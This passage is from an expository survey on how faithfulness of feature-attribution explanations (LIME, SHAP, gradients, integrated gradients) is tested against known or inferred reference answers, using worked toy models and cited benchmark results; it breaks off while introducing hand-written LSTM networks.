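# Known, inferred and unknown ground truths for testing whether explanations are faithful

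## What a reference is and why faithfulness tests need one

Explainable AI is a field of machine learning research that tries to tell people why a model produced its output. Its main tools are explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and return an explanation. For a text classifier, the explanation is most often a feature attribution, which scores each word by its importance to the output. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what the model relied on. To check this directly, a researcher would need to know what the model relied on from some source other than the explanation. This independent answer is called the reference, or ground truth, and it is not available for most models.

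### One review, several explanations

To make explanation methods easier to compare, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, presented a software library that runs several of them on the same model. One of their demonstrations uses a multilingual sentiment classifier and the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The joke is at the film's expense, but the classifier gave the positive label a probability of 0.92. Three of the methods scored the words like this:

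| Word | SHAP | LIME | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

A negative score from SHAP or LIME means that the word pushed the model away from the positive label. If SHAP is right, the two "greats" accounted for the prediction and "nap" had no effect. If LIME is right, the second "great" counted against the positive label and "nap" supported it most. The gradient method also ranks "nap" first. A developer who trusts SHAP will look for more sarcastic uses of "great" to train on, while one who trusts LIME will want to know what the model has learned about the word "nap".

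Most readers will side with SHAP because its scores make sense of the mistake, but making sense to readers doesn't make an explanation faithful to the model. Neural networks pick up associations that no person would use. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) cites the finding that a model can do decently at judging whether one sentence follows from another when it sees only the second sentence. An odd explanation may therefore be an accurate report of an odd model. As Hao (2020) points out in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, when a method marks a word as relevant, either the model used the word or the method misjudged its importance. The highlighting looks the same in both cases.

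Whether an explanation looks sensible or odd does not show whether it is faithful. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of integrated gradients, a method whose early demonstrations neatly highlighted the object in a photograph. People would look there too, and the textbook calls approving of the method for that reason a severe case of confirmation bias.

Agreement between explanation methods can't serve as the reference either. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared the word rankings that different methods produced for 500 examples from each of five datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For a small transformer model judging sentences from film reviews, LIME and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.29. Integrated gradients agreed more closely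 with a version of SHAP, at 0.50, but that version is itself an approximation built on integrated gradients. A majority vote would therefore favour methods that are built alike. Neely and colleagues doubt that any one method can serve as the standard for the rest, and they recommend checking whether explanations match human intuition, which is reasonable to want to know but is a different property from faithfulness.

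### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most later work takes its definitions of faithfulness and plausibility from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. To show why the difference matters, the paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will act on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

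Human-marked words are a poor substitute for a reference, though several public datasets supply them. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) included overlap with such words among their measures in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, but conceded that high overlap does not necessarily mean that the scores explain the model's predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Annotators also mark the words that support the correct answer, but an explanation must account for the model's wrong answers too.

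In the nap sentence, for example, an annotator looking for words that reveal the reviewer's opinion would surely mark "nap". LIME would then get credit for ranking "nap" first, even though it scored the word as a reason to call the review positive.

*ICE* (2026) measured both agreement with people and faithfulness for three language models, on a dataset of sentence pairs with human-marked words. The correlation between the two was below 0.04 in absolute value for every model. The faithfulness scores came from altering the input, a procedure with its own problems, so the result does not prove that the properties are unrelated, but it gives no support for using one as a stand-in for the other.

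An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as an account of what the model relied on.

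### What existing tests assume

To test whether an explanation matches "the true reasoning process of the model", researchers must first decide what a reasoning process is and when two of them are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests were based on three assumptions about these questions. They describe the assumptions but do not defend them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If so, a method is unfaithful whenever it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same predictions. Some explanations can make predictions themselves, such as a small decision tree fitted to a network's outputs. Under the same assumption, the tree is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the network's.

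This is the easiest of the three to attack. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reject it outright in *Unifying VXAI* because models with the same outward behaviour can have radically different inner workings. Hao gives a clear example of two hand-built networks that solve the same letter-pattern task perfectly, one by keeping counters and the other by stepping through the states of a simple automaton. How serious this objection is depends on what the explanation is supposed to report. The two networks use different mechanisms, but their answers depend on the same letters, so it is still reasonable to expect a method that only scores letters to give similar results for both.

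The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation is therefore suspect if it changes sharply when the input and output have barely changed. Jacovi and Goldberg note that one bad pair of inputs is enough to fail a method, but no practical number of good pairs is enough to pass it. The test is also hard to apply to text, because a word cannot change by a tiny amount the way a pixel's brightness can.

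The linearity assumption holds that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that their contributions are independent. A list of scores, one per word, can be faithful only if something like this assumption is true. Tests that remove the top-scored words and watch the output also depend on it. Language often violates the assumption. For example, in "a great nap" the effect of "great" on the meaning depends on the noun beside it, which separate scores for the two words cannot express.

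Tests built on these assumptions have mostly produced counterexamples. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. They argue that an explanation only approximates what the model did, so it loses information and must differ from the model's reasoning on some inputs. A search for such inputs will therefore succeed against every method and will not separate the good methods from the bad. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and they suggest grading it either by model and task (a method might be good enough for film reviews but not for question answering) or by region of the input space, down to single inputs. They left the actual scale to others. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that the formal definitions proposed since then rank explanations differently.

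### The methods under test

The same few attribution methods appear in nearly every experiment. To see how they differ, suppose a toy classifier outputs 1 if a review contains at least one "great" and 0 otherwise. Its output is f = min(1, x₁ + x₂), where x₁ is 1 if the first "great" is present and 0 if not, and x₂ is defined the same way for the second. The nap review has both, so f = 1.

- Occlusion removes one word, or replaces it with zeros, and records how far the output falls. Here the other "great" keeps the output at 1, so each "great" scores 0.
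- Gradient, also called saliency, is the derivative of the output with respect to each input value: how fast the output would move if that value moved slightly. The toy function is flat once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, so both scores are again 0.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the input value itself, as a rough estimate of the value's whole contribution. In the toy it is 1 × 0 = 0.
- Integrated gradients addresses the flat spots. It starts from a baseline input, a neutral one such as all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the real value and the baseline value. In the toy the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each "great" scores ½. The scores sum to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.
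- Shapley values come from game theory, with the features as players and the prediction as the payout. A word's value is the average change it causes when it joins the words already present, over every order in which the words could arrive. Whichever "great" arrives first changes the output from 0 to 1, so each scores ½. Seven tokens already allow 128 combinations of present and absent, and the number doubles with each further token, which is why SHAP, the usual software for this, relies on approximations.
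- LIME makes many altered copies of the input with words missing, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The fitted weights are the scores. In the toy they land between 0 and ½, depending on how steeply the weighting falls off.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units in proportion to what they contributed. If the toy network first adds x₁ and x₂ and then caps the sum, each "great" receives about ½.

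Even for a model with a one-line rule, methods can give different scores without any of them malfunctioning. Occlusion gives each "great" a score of zero because removing just one leaves the output unchanged, while Shapley values divide the credit and give each "great" half. So even when everyone can read the model, a test needs a decision about what the right scores would be. Occlusion fails if both "greats" must outrank every other word, and Shapley values fail if a score must equal the effect of removing the word.

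### Where a reference can come from

Ideally, every prediction would come with a table of correct scores. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) points out in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if anyone could extract such scores from an opaque model, the model would not be opaque and explanation methods would have no purpose. Researchers have worked around this problem in three ways.

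Researchers can test an explanation method on a transparent model, such as a linear model or a small decision tree, whose computation a person can follow in full, or on a network whose weights they have set by hand. They can then read the right answer directly from the model, so that answer is a known reference. This approach assumes that a method's successes and failures on models simple enough to read will carry over to models that are not. Akhavan Rahnama, who prefers this kind of test, admits that this step is not straightforward, since people developed these methods for opaque models.

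Researchers can instead keep an ordinary trained model and choose a task whose structure limits how any model could succeed at it. To choose between "is" and "are" in a long sentence, a model needs to know whether the subject is singular or plural. If it consistently chooses correctly, the subject should be among the words it relied on. This is an inferred reference, and it holds only if the model has no other way to get the right answer. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (2019) argues that such tests assume a network cannot learn from irrelevant objects, which nobody can strictly guarantee. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the model's prediction. Only the features that influence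 the prediction are a reference for faithfulness. The task's structure shows which features determine the label, and the model's success is the evidence that these same features influence its prediction.

Other tests use no reference. They check whether the explanation fits the model's behaviour, for instance by removing the marked words to see whether the output changes. The premise is that the model's behaviour under such changes reveals what it relied on for the original input. But when a check fails, it can be unclear whether the explanation is wrong or the model responded erratically to the altered input. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem, and finds it in every kind of test except those that take their reference from a transparent model. It affects inferred references too, because the model may not have learned what the task's designer intended.

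Researchers disagree about how much a test is worth without a reference. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trace the unstable results of many popular measures to the lack of an external standard, and compare using them to judging how well an algorithm has sorted data into groups when nobody knows the true groups. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) goes further and argues that tests of explanations in ordinary language, including its own, measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, not whether its explanations are faithful.

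### A reliable method and a right explanation

A developer puzzling over the nap review might ask whether SHAP is a reliable method, or whether its scores for this sentence, from this classifier, are correct. These questions are easy to confuse, and evidence on one can be of almost no use for answering the other. Suppose a method had found the right word in 95 of 100 trials on transparent models. That would be a good reason to choose it over a method that found it in 60, but the nap review could still be one of the failures. The 95 per cent rate might not even apply to the review, since the trials used different models.

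Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications that introduced measures of explanation quality, and their classification includes this distinction. "Ex-situ" measures assess a method in general, by requiring specially prepared models or data or by altering the model. "In-situ" measures assess a particular explanation with the original model and input. They argue that only in-situ measures give information about the explanation at hand. Known references are ex-situ by construction. Inferred references come closer to in-situ, since they can test the model a developer cares about, but only on inputs that have the required structure. Removing words works on any input, including a sarcastic film review, which lacks that structure.

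Attanasio and colleagues settled their case this way. Deleting the words that SHAP ranked highest lowered the probability of the positive label by 0.41 on average, over deletions of different sizes, compared with 0.01 for LIME. They concluded that the word "great" pushes this classifier towards a positive verdict whatever the context. These figures are evidence about this particular sentence, which no result from a transparent model could be. How strong that evidence is depends on how the classifier treats a review with half its words missing.

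## Known reference: linear models and decision trees

To test an explanation method against a known reference, researchers train a transparent model, such as a logistic regression on a few features or a small decision tree, and inspect it to see which features it uses. They then run the explanation method as if the model were opaque, and score the overlap between the features in the explanation and the features the model uses.

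An overview by the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) lists a dozen studies that tested explanation methods on readable models. If a model uses only some of the features, researchers usually measure recall, the share of used features that the explanation includes, or precision, the share of included features that the model uses. If the reference gives every feature a number, they measure the similarity or error between those numbers and the explanation's. Numerical references have caused much more trouble, because even a linear model does not determine what the numbers should be.

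### The LIME experiment

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME. They used two collections of 2,000 product reviews, one about books and one about DVDs. For each collection, they trained classifiers on 1,600 reviews to separate positive from negative ones, and kept 400 for testing. The classifiers received each review as a bag of words, which records the words in the review but not their order. For the faithfulness test, the researchers trained a sparse logistic regression and a decision tree, restricted both to at most ten words for any one review, and used those words as the reference.

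Each explanation method could select up to ten words per review. LIME used 15,000 altered copies of the review. The other methods were random selection, a greedy procedure and Parzen. The greedy procedure removed the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. Parzen built a smooth approximation of the whole classifier and selected the words with the largest gradients.

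LIME's average recall was above 90 per cent for both models on both collections. Parzen's was low, and "Why Should I Trust You?" attributes this to the difficulty of approximating a classifier with so many input features. The greedy procedure did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on trees, where changing one word often has no effect on the prediction.

This is a good result for a method that can only query the classifier, but recall is a lenient measure. If the classifier uses four words in a review, LIME scores 100 per cent by naming those four, whatever other six words it names. Recall also ignores the order of the words and their signs, so a method gets full credit for naming a word even if it wrongly presents that word as counting in the film's favour. The tree results are better evidence than the logistic regression results, because LIME works by fitting a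 sparse linear model, which is similar to the logistic regression it was explaining.

### One linear model, several correct answers

A linear model computes

f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where b is a constant, xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The standard attribution methods score its features differently:

- The gradient for feature i is wᵢ for every input.
- Gradient times input is therefore wᵢxᵢ, the term that the feature adds to the sum.
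- For integrated gradients, the gradient is wᵢ all along the path, so the average is wᵢ too. If the baseline is the mean of each feature, written mᵢ, the score is wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ).
- Shapley values need a rule for what the model receives when a feature is absent. The interventional rule fills the gap with values from a reference dataset and averages the outputs. In a linear model this amounts to inserting the mean. When feature i joins, its term changes from wᵢmᵢ to wᵢxᵢ, whichever features are already there. The change is the same in every order of arrival, so the Shapley value is again wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ).

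The differences can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Take a model with three features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Order by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | |
| Value in this input | 1 | 4 | 10 | |
| Mean | 0 | 4 | 2 | |
| Gradient | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | −4 | 5 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from the mean, or interventional Shapley | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3, 1, 2 |

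All three rankings are correct. The gradient measures how much the output would change if a feature rose by one unit. Gradient times input gives each feature's contribution to the sum. The scores in the last row add up to 6, the difference between the output for this input and the output for an average input. Feature 2 subtracts 4 from both outputs, so it explains none of the difference.

The quantities are also affected differently by changes that leave the predictions the same. If someone records feature 3 in units a thousand times smaller, its value becomes 10,000 and its weight 0.0005. The gradient shrinks a thousandfold, while the other two scores do not change. If someone instead adds 100 to every value of feature 3 and lowers b by 50 to compensate, gradient times input rises from 5 to 55, while the score measured from the mean remains 4.

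The same attribution method can give different answers depending on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list an all-zeros input, the mean and a sample from the training data as common baselines. With an all-zeros baseline, integrated gradients gives wᵢxᵢ and so belongs one row higher in the table. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that when two methods disagree, it usually makes little sense to ask which is correct.

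*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses another notion of importance, in which a set of features is sufficient if fixing them guarantees the decision while the others vary within given bounds. A neural additive model adds up the outputs of small networks, one per feature, so people can plot each feature's effect. On a dataset of home-loan applicants, small changes to feature 15 or 18 can flip a positive output, though a user looking at the plots might conclude that feature 1 alone guarantees it.

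The same thing happens in the three-feature example. Suppose b is 0, a positive output means approval, and every feature can move by up to 1.5. The output is 3. If feature 1 stays fixed, the output cannot fall below 0.75, so feature 1 alone guarantees approval. Feature 3 makes the largest contribution according to both of the last two rows of the table, but if only feature 3 stays fixed, the output can fall to −1.5.

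### How the reference picks the winner

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, built a public benchmark that includes a logistic regression for each of its datasets. Their reference was the model's coefficients, the wᵢ. They explained up to 1,000 test cases per dataset and compared each explanation with the coefficients in several ways. Their rank correlations for two of the datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation, were:

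| Method | Home-loan applicants (HELOC) | Adult income |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.876 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.319 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.215 |
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.003 |

This comparison does not rank the methods from best to worst, because the test favors the gradient method. A logistic regression passes a linear sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability p. The gradient of p with respect to feature i is p(1 − p)wᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. Since p(1 − p) is the same for every feature, the gradients always put the features in the same order as the coefficients, and no method could score higher. SHAP was very unlikely to score best, since even exact Shapley values depend on the feature's value and its mean as well as its weight.

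The perfect score for integrated gradients is odd. The method normally ends by multiplying by xᵢ − baseline, so it would rank features by wᵢ(xᵢ − baseline), which does not match the coefficients in general. The ranking would match if the software left out that multiplication.

A second measure in OpenXAI gives the same ranking, but it relies on the same definition of importance. It adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and records how far the prediction moves. In a linear model, the effect of a small amount of noise on a feature depends only on that feature's weight. On the home-loan data, the average movement was 0.076 for the gradient and LIME and 0.045 for SHAP.

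In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) reject raw coefficients as a reference for LIME and SHAP because LIME rescales each feature by its standard deviation before fitting its linear model, and SHAP measures contributions relative to the average. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore convert every explanation into the amount that each term adds to the output before comparing it with the model.

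Carmichael and Scheirer's models are sums of terms, and a term can depend on several features jointly. SHAP and LIME, however, score features one at a time. If the model has a term for features 1 and 2 together, it has no separate score for feature 1 to compare with the explanation's. Carmichael and Scheirer's matching algorithm therefore finds the smallest groups of features that the model and the explanation have in common. Here it adds the explanation's scores for features 1 and 2 and compares the total with the joint term.

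By this reference, SHAP is far more accurate than LIME. The paper measures error by cosine distance, which is 0 when two lists of contributions are in the same proportions. On home-loan data from the same source that OpenXAI used, it tests a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per term, and an additive neural network. For the generalised additive model, SHAP's error was 0.003 and LIME's was 0.949. For the neural network, SHAP's was 0.001 and LIME's was 0.193. These models differ from OpenXAI's logistic regression, but the algebra above gives reason to expect this reversal when the reference changes from weights to contributions.

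SHAP now has the built-in advantage, because exact interventional Shapley values would have an error of zero in this test. In a sum of terms, when a feature has its own term, its Shapley value is that term minus the term's average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back. When several features share a term, their Shapley values for it add up to the whole term minus its average, so the error is still zero. SHAP's errors in this test therefore come from the software's approximations.

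Those approximations got worse as the models grew. Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 synthetic models, varying the number of features, the number of joint terms and how many features each term combined. For every method, including SHAP, disagreement with the reference increased with each of the three. An exact definition is of limited use if the software can't compute it on a model with many features.

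The experiments also show that scores can add up to the correct total even when the individual scores are wrong. In the three-feature example, scores of 6, 0 and 0 have the same correct total as 2, 0 and 4. Carmichael and Scheirer checked whether the methods whose totals best predicted the model's output also had the most faithful scores. The rank correlation between accuracy of the totals and faithfulness of the scores ranged from 0.2, for the additive model of home-loan data, to 1.0, for a neural network on data about criminal defendants.

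### Results that the definitions do not explain

In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) chose the remaining candidate, wᵢxᵢ. They explained the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which for a logistic regression is exactly the linear sum. The log odds can be written as a similar sum for naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each feature as a separate piece of evidence. Rahnama and colleagues accept that a score can be split in infinitely many ways, but argue that the model itself uses only one of them.

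Scoring each feature by its weight times its value always gives a feature with a value of zero a score of zero, so an absence can never count as a reason. In the paper's small example, both weights are 0.422 and the input is (1, 0), so the scores are 0.422 and 0. If each feature equals 1 in half of the inputs, measuring values from the mean gives scores of 0.211 and −0.211, and the missing feature matters as much as the present one.

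They tested LIME, SHAP and local permutation importance on 20 datasets. Local permutation importance replaces a feature's value with the values from other rows and averages the change in the output. For logistic regression, the average rank correlations with the reference were 0.497 for LIME, 0.396 for SHAP and 0.550 for local permutation importance. SHAP's correlations ranged from 0.898 on a banknote dataset to −0.301 on an insurance dataset. They were surprised that local permutation importance did best, because it doesn't try to split the output into parts, and they had no explanation for the result.

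By their formula, local permutation importance for a logistic regression is wᵢ(mᵢ − xᵢ), which is the interventional Shapley value with its sign reversed. They ranked features by absolute value, so the method should tie with exact Shapley values when both use the same reference data. The gap between the two is therefore surprising, and must come from the software or its settings.

The numerical features were standardised to have a mean of zero, which makes wᵢxᵢ and wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) the same. The banknote data has only numerical features, so both methods should have scored close to 1 on it. Local permutation importance reached only 0.778, so something besides the choice of definition lowered these scores.

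When Rahnama and colleagues scaled features to run from 0 to 1 instead, LIME's average score fell from 0.497 to 0.150 and that of local permutation importance fell from 0.550 to 0.165, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. They suspect that the methods make hidden assumptions about how features are distributed. But the new scaling also moved the means away from zero, which changed the reference, so even a method that always computed wᵢ(xᵢ − mᵢ) correctly would have scored lower.

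*Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023), the journal version, extended the test to 40 datasets and to linear regression. LIME and SHAP passed on linear regression but often failed on logistic regression and naive Bayes. Overall they beat local permutation importance, the reverse of the earlier rank-correlation result. The log odds of a logistic regression are as linear as the output of a linear regression, so the shape of the function can't have made logistic regression harder to explain. The datasets, their scaling and the settings of the methods are more likely causes. Until someone has separated their effects, a low score for LIME in such a test is weak evidence against LIME.

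### What a decision tree uses

A decision tree seems to have a more obvious reference, namely the tests on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf the input reaches. For example, a tree might first check whether a review contains "great" and label it positive if it does. If not, the tree checks for "superb" and labels the review positive if the word is there and negative otherwise.

A review with "superb" but not "great" goes through both tests, but the test for "great" doesn't affect its label, because every review with "superb" is labelled positive. If the reference is the set of words on the path, an explanation that names only "superb" still has a recall of just 50 per cent. The text version of LIME could never name "great" here, because it only removes words that the review contains.

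If a review contains both words, the tree stops at "great" and never checks for "superb". Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, as with the two "greats" in the toy classifier, and this is how the greedy procedure in the LIME experiment could fail on trees. Shapley values measured against a review with neither word again split the credit, so "superb" gets half even though the tree never checked for it.

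Whether this is a mistake depends on what the reference should record. Swapping the two tests produces a tree that gives every review the same label as the original tree does, but takes a different path for this one. The Shapley values do not change. They are wrong for both trees if a reference should list the steps the model took, but defensible for both if it should show how the output depends on the input, in which case the path is the misleading reference. Jacovi and Goldberg's model assumption raises the same disagreement about networks with equal predictions.

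A path through a decision tree also mixes features that matter at different scales. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) generated data with eight features by dividing the input space with a known tree and giving each leaf its own linear rule. The paper then used LIME to explain random forests and boosted trees trained on the data. LIME found the three features that the known tree split on, but missed the three that mattered inside the leaf. It found those three when it drew its altered copies of the input from a tenth of the original distance.

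Both answers are reasonable, because the splits determine the label over a wide area and the linear rule determines it within one leaf. A researcher who used only one of the two lists as a reference would have called LIME unfaithful at one setting and faithful at the other. The known tree is also only an indirect reference for the forests, because they had to learn it from the data.

### Correlated features

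Suppose two features always have the same value, such as a temperature stored in two columns. A linear model can use the first column, the second or the average of both, with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½). These three models have different references, but they make identical predictions on real data.

LIME and interventional Shapley values can tell the three models apart because they change one column without the other, but this means running the model on inputs that never occur. Conditional Shapley values avoid such inputs by filling in an absent feature with values that fit the features present. But either column's value then determines the other's, so each column gets half the credit in all three models, even when its weight is zero. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions of Shapley values are equal only if the features are independent.

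Correlation between features does the most harm when researchers take the reference from the rule that generated the labels rather than from the trained model. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dataset in which features A and B determine the label, C is correlated with A, and D is correlated with B. A model may learn to use C and D instead and still be very accurate. An explanation that correctly names C and D then fails the test because the reference lists A and B.

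Their own synthetic data avoids this because its features are independent and its inputs fall into well-separated clusters, each with its own important features. They prove that the most accurate possible model on such data must use the features that determine the labels. Training may not reach that accuracy, so the proof does not cover every model that performs well.

*Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth* (Guidotti, 2021) generates synthetic transparent classifiers whose reasons are available by design. According to Rahnama and colleagues, the procedure for numerical data finds the point on the decision boundary closest to the input and uses the derivative of the generating formula at that point as the reference. This derivative is wᵢ if the formula is linear, but if the formula is curved, it describes the boundary point rather than the input being explained.

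The problem persists in newer work. *A Novel Approach for Benchmarking Local Binary Classification XAI Methods* (Moustafa, 2025) generated 4,082 datasets, each with 10,000 rows, 48 features and a mixture of up to 12 labelling rules. It uses the features behind each row's label as the reference. It trained a standard model on every dataset and kept eleven datasets, ranging from the one where the model performed worst to the one where it performed best. The eleven vary in difficulty, but where the model performs worst it has probably not learned the rules, in which case a faithful explanation should differ from the reference. The overall score also gives more weight to complex datasets, where this is most likely to happen.

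### Suppressor variables

A feature can be useful to a model even if it has nothing to do with the label. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let a noise value n be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of y. The first feature is the label plus the noise, x₁ = y + n, and the second is the noise alone, x₂ = n.

A model that uses only x₁ can get 75 per cent of the labels right. Half the time x₁ is 2 or −2, which determines the label. Otherwise x₁ is 0, and the model can do no better than chance. A model that uses only x₂ can never do better than chance. The model f = x₁ − x₂ uses both, subtracting the noise, and is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, and *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) uses the same construction with the same weights, 1 and −1.

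For the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1, the output is 1. The gradient gives the two features scores of equal size. Gradient times input gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, so all the credit goes to the feature that is unrelated to the label. Interventional Shapley values give the same scores because both features have mean zero. Conditional Shapley values give each feature ½, because neither feature alone gives any information about y here.

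In a series of papers, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues have argued that such credit is a mistake. Under their tentative definition, a feature is important if it is statistically associated with the label, and x₂ is not. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested a range of methods on linear data with built-in suppressors and found that various methods failed to identify the suppressors as unimportant. On this basis, the paper also disputes claims made for LIME.

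*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that explanations that highlight suppressors can mislead people. An expert who does not expect to see a suppressor may think a sound model is wrong. An explanation may also suggest changing a feature to get a different outcome, but if that feature is a suppressor, changing it alters the prediction but not the outcome. Suppose a blood test reads higher in warm rooms, and a model subtracts the effect of room temperature. A high score for temperature could lead a doctor to think that warm rooms affect the disease.

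The argument for crediting suppressors rests on Agarwal and colleagues' view that explanations should explain the behaviour of the underlying model, not the data. By that standard, the reference has to include x₂. Replacing x₂ with its mean of zero would change the output to x₁, and the model would no longer favour either label on half of all inputs.

The model-first side has the better case on faithfulness, because faithfulness concerns what the model relied on. Association with the label also fails as a reference in the opposite direction, because it counts an exact copy of a useful feature as important even if the model gives the copy a weight of zero. But Haufe, Wilming and colleagues are right that a doctor cannot learn from a faithful score whether a feature is related to the disease. How often this misleads people is unclear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor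 variables* concedes that the practical effect is hard to estimate, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field.

### What a pass or a failure shows

Most researchers who run these tests treat passing them as a minimum requirement. Rahnama and colleagues write that a method that performs well on simple tasks may not do so on complex ones, but that a method that fails on a simple task is very unlikely to be accurate on a complex one. Carmichael and Scheirer argue similarly that typical neural networks have more interactions between features than the models used in their tests, so a method that does badly on the test models should not be expected to do well on opaque ones.

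Failure on a readable model justifies rejecting an explanation method only if the reference is the quantity that the method tries to compute. Without that condition, SHAP's correlation of 0.29 in OpenXAI would rule it out, although it was almost perfect in Carmichael and Scheirer's test. Rejecting the method also assumes that simpler models are easier to explain, and Carmichael and Scheirer's results include a counterexample. LIME's error was much larger for the generalised additive model than for the additive neural network on all three tabular datasets, including 0.781 against 0.062 on the data about criminal defendants. A bad result on one readable model is therefore a reason to look for the cause before rejecting the method.

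When the definitions do match, a failure means that the software does not compute what it should, on a model where anyone can check the answer. A pass rules out that kind of error for models of the type tested. It is weaker evidence about large networks, mainly because linear models leave out the situations in which explanation methods disagree.

With an all-zeros baseline, occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give wᵢxᵢ on a linear model, so a test on linear models cannot distinguish them. If the model is f = x₁x₂ and both inputs are 1, occlusion and gradient times input give each feature 1, while integrated gradients and Shapley values give each ½. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018) compares four ways of summarising a whole model as a sum of separate effects. It finds that they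 differ in how they treat the non-additive parts of the model, which tests on linear models would not have revealed.

Linear models are also easier for LIME to explain because their slope is the same everywhere, so the distance between the altered copies and the original matters little. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. Altered inputs are also less of a problem for a linear model, which responds to a half-deleted review by dropping the missing terms from its sum. A large network may respond in ways that have little to do with how it processed the full text.

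Linear models and small trees also have no hidden layers, so they can't be used to test whether a method such as layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit back through a network correctly. That test requires a neural network in which every weight has a known purpose, so some researchers set the weights by hand.

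## Known reference: neural networks written by hand

A neural network's weights are ordinary numbers, and a researcher can choose them instead of finding them by training. The toy classifier that outputs 1 for a review with at least one "great" needs only two hidden units:

f = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

For zero, one and two "greats" this gives 0, 1 and 1.

Training a network on designed data gives less certainty about what it relies on than writing it by hand. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on pictures whose labels depended on objects both at the centre and at the edge. The classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training data while ignoring the objects at the centre.

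### A network that counts

Hao wrote the weights of four LSTMs. An LSTM reads its input one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new value.

The gates are numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep, and the input gate sets how much of the new value to add. The output depends on the tanh of the memory, which is between −1 and 1.

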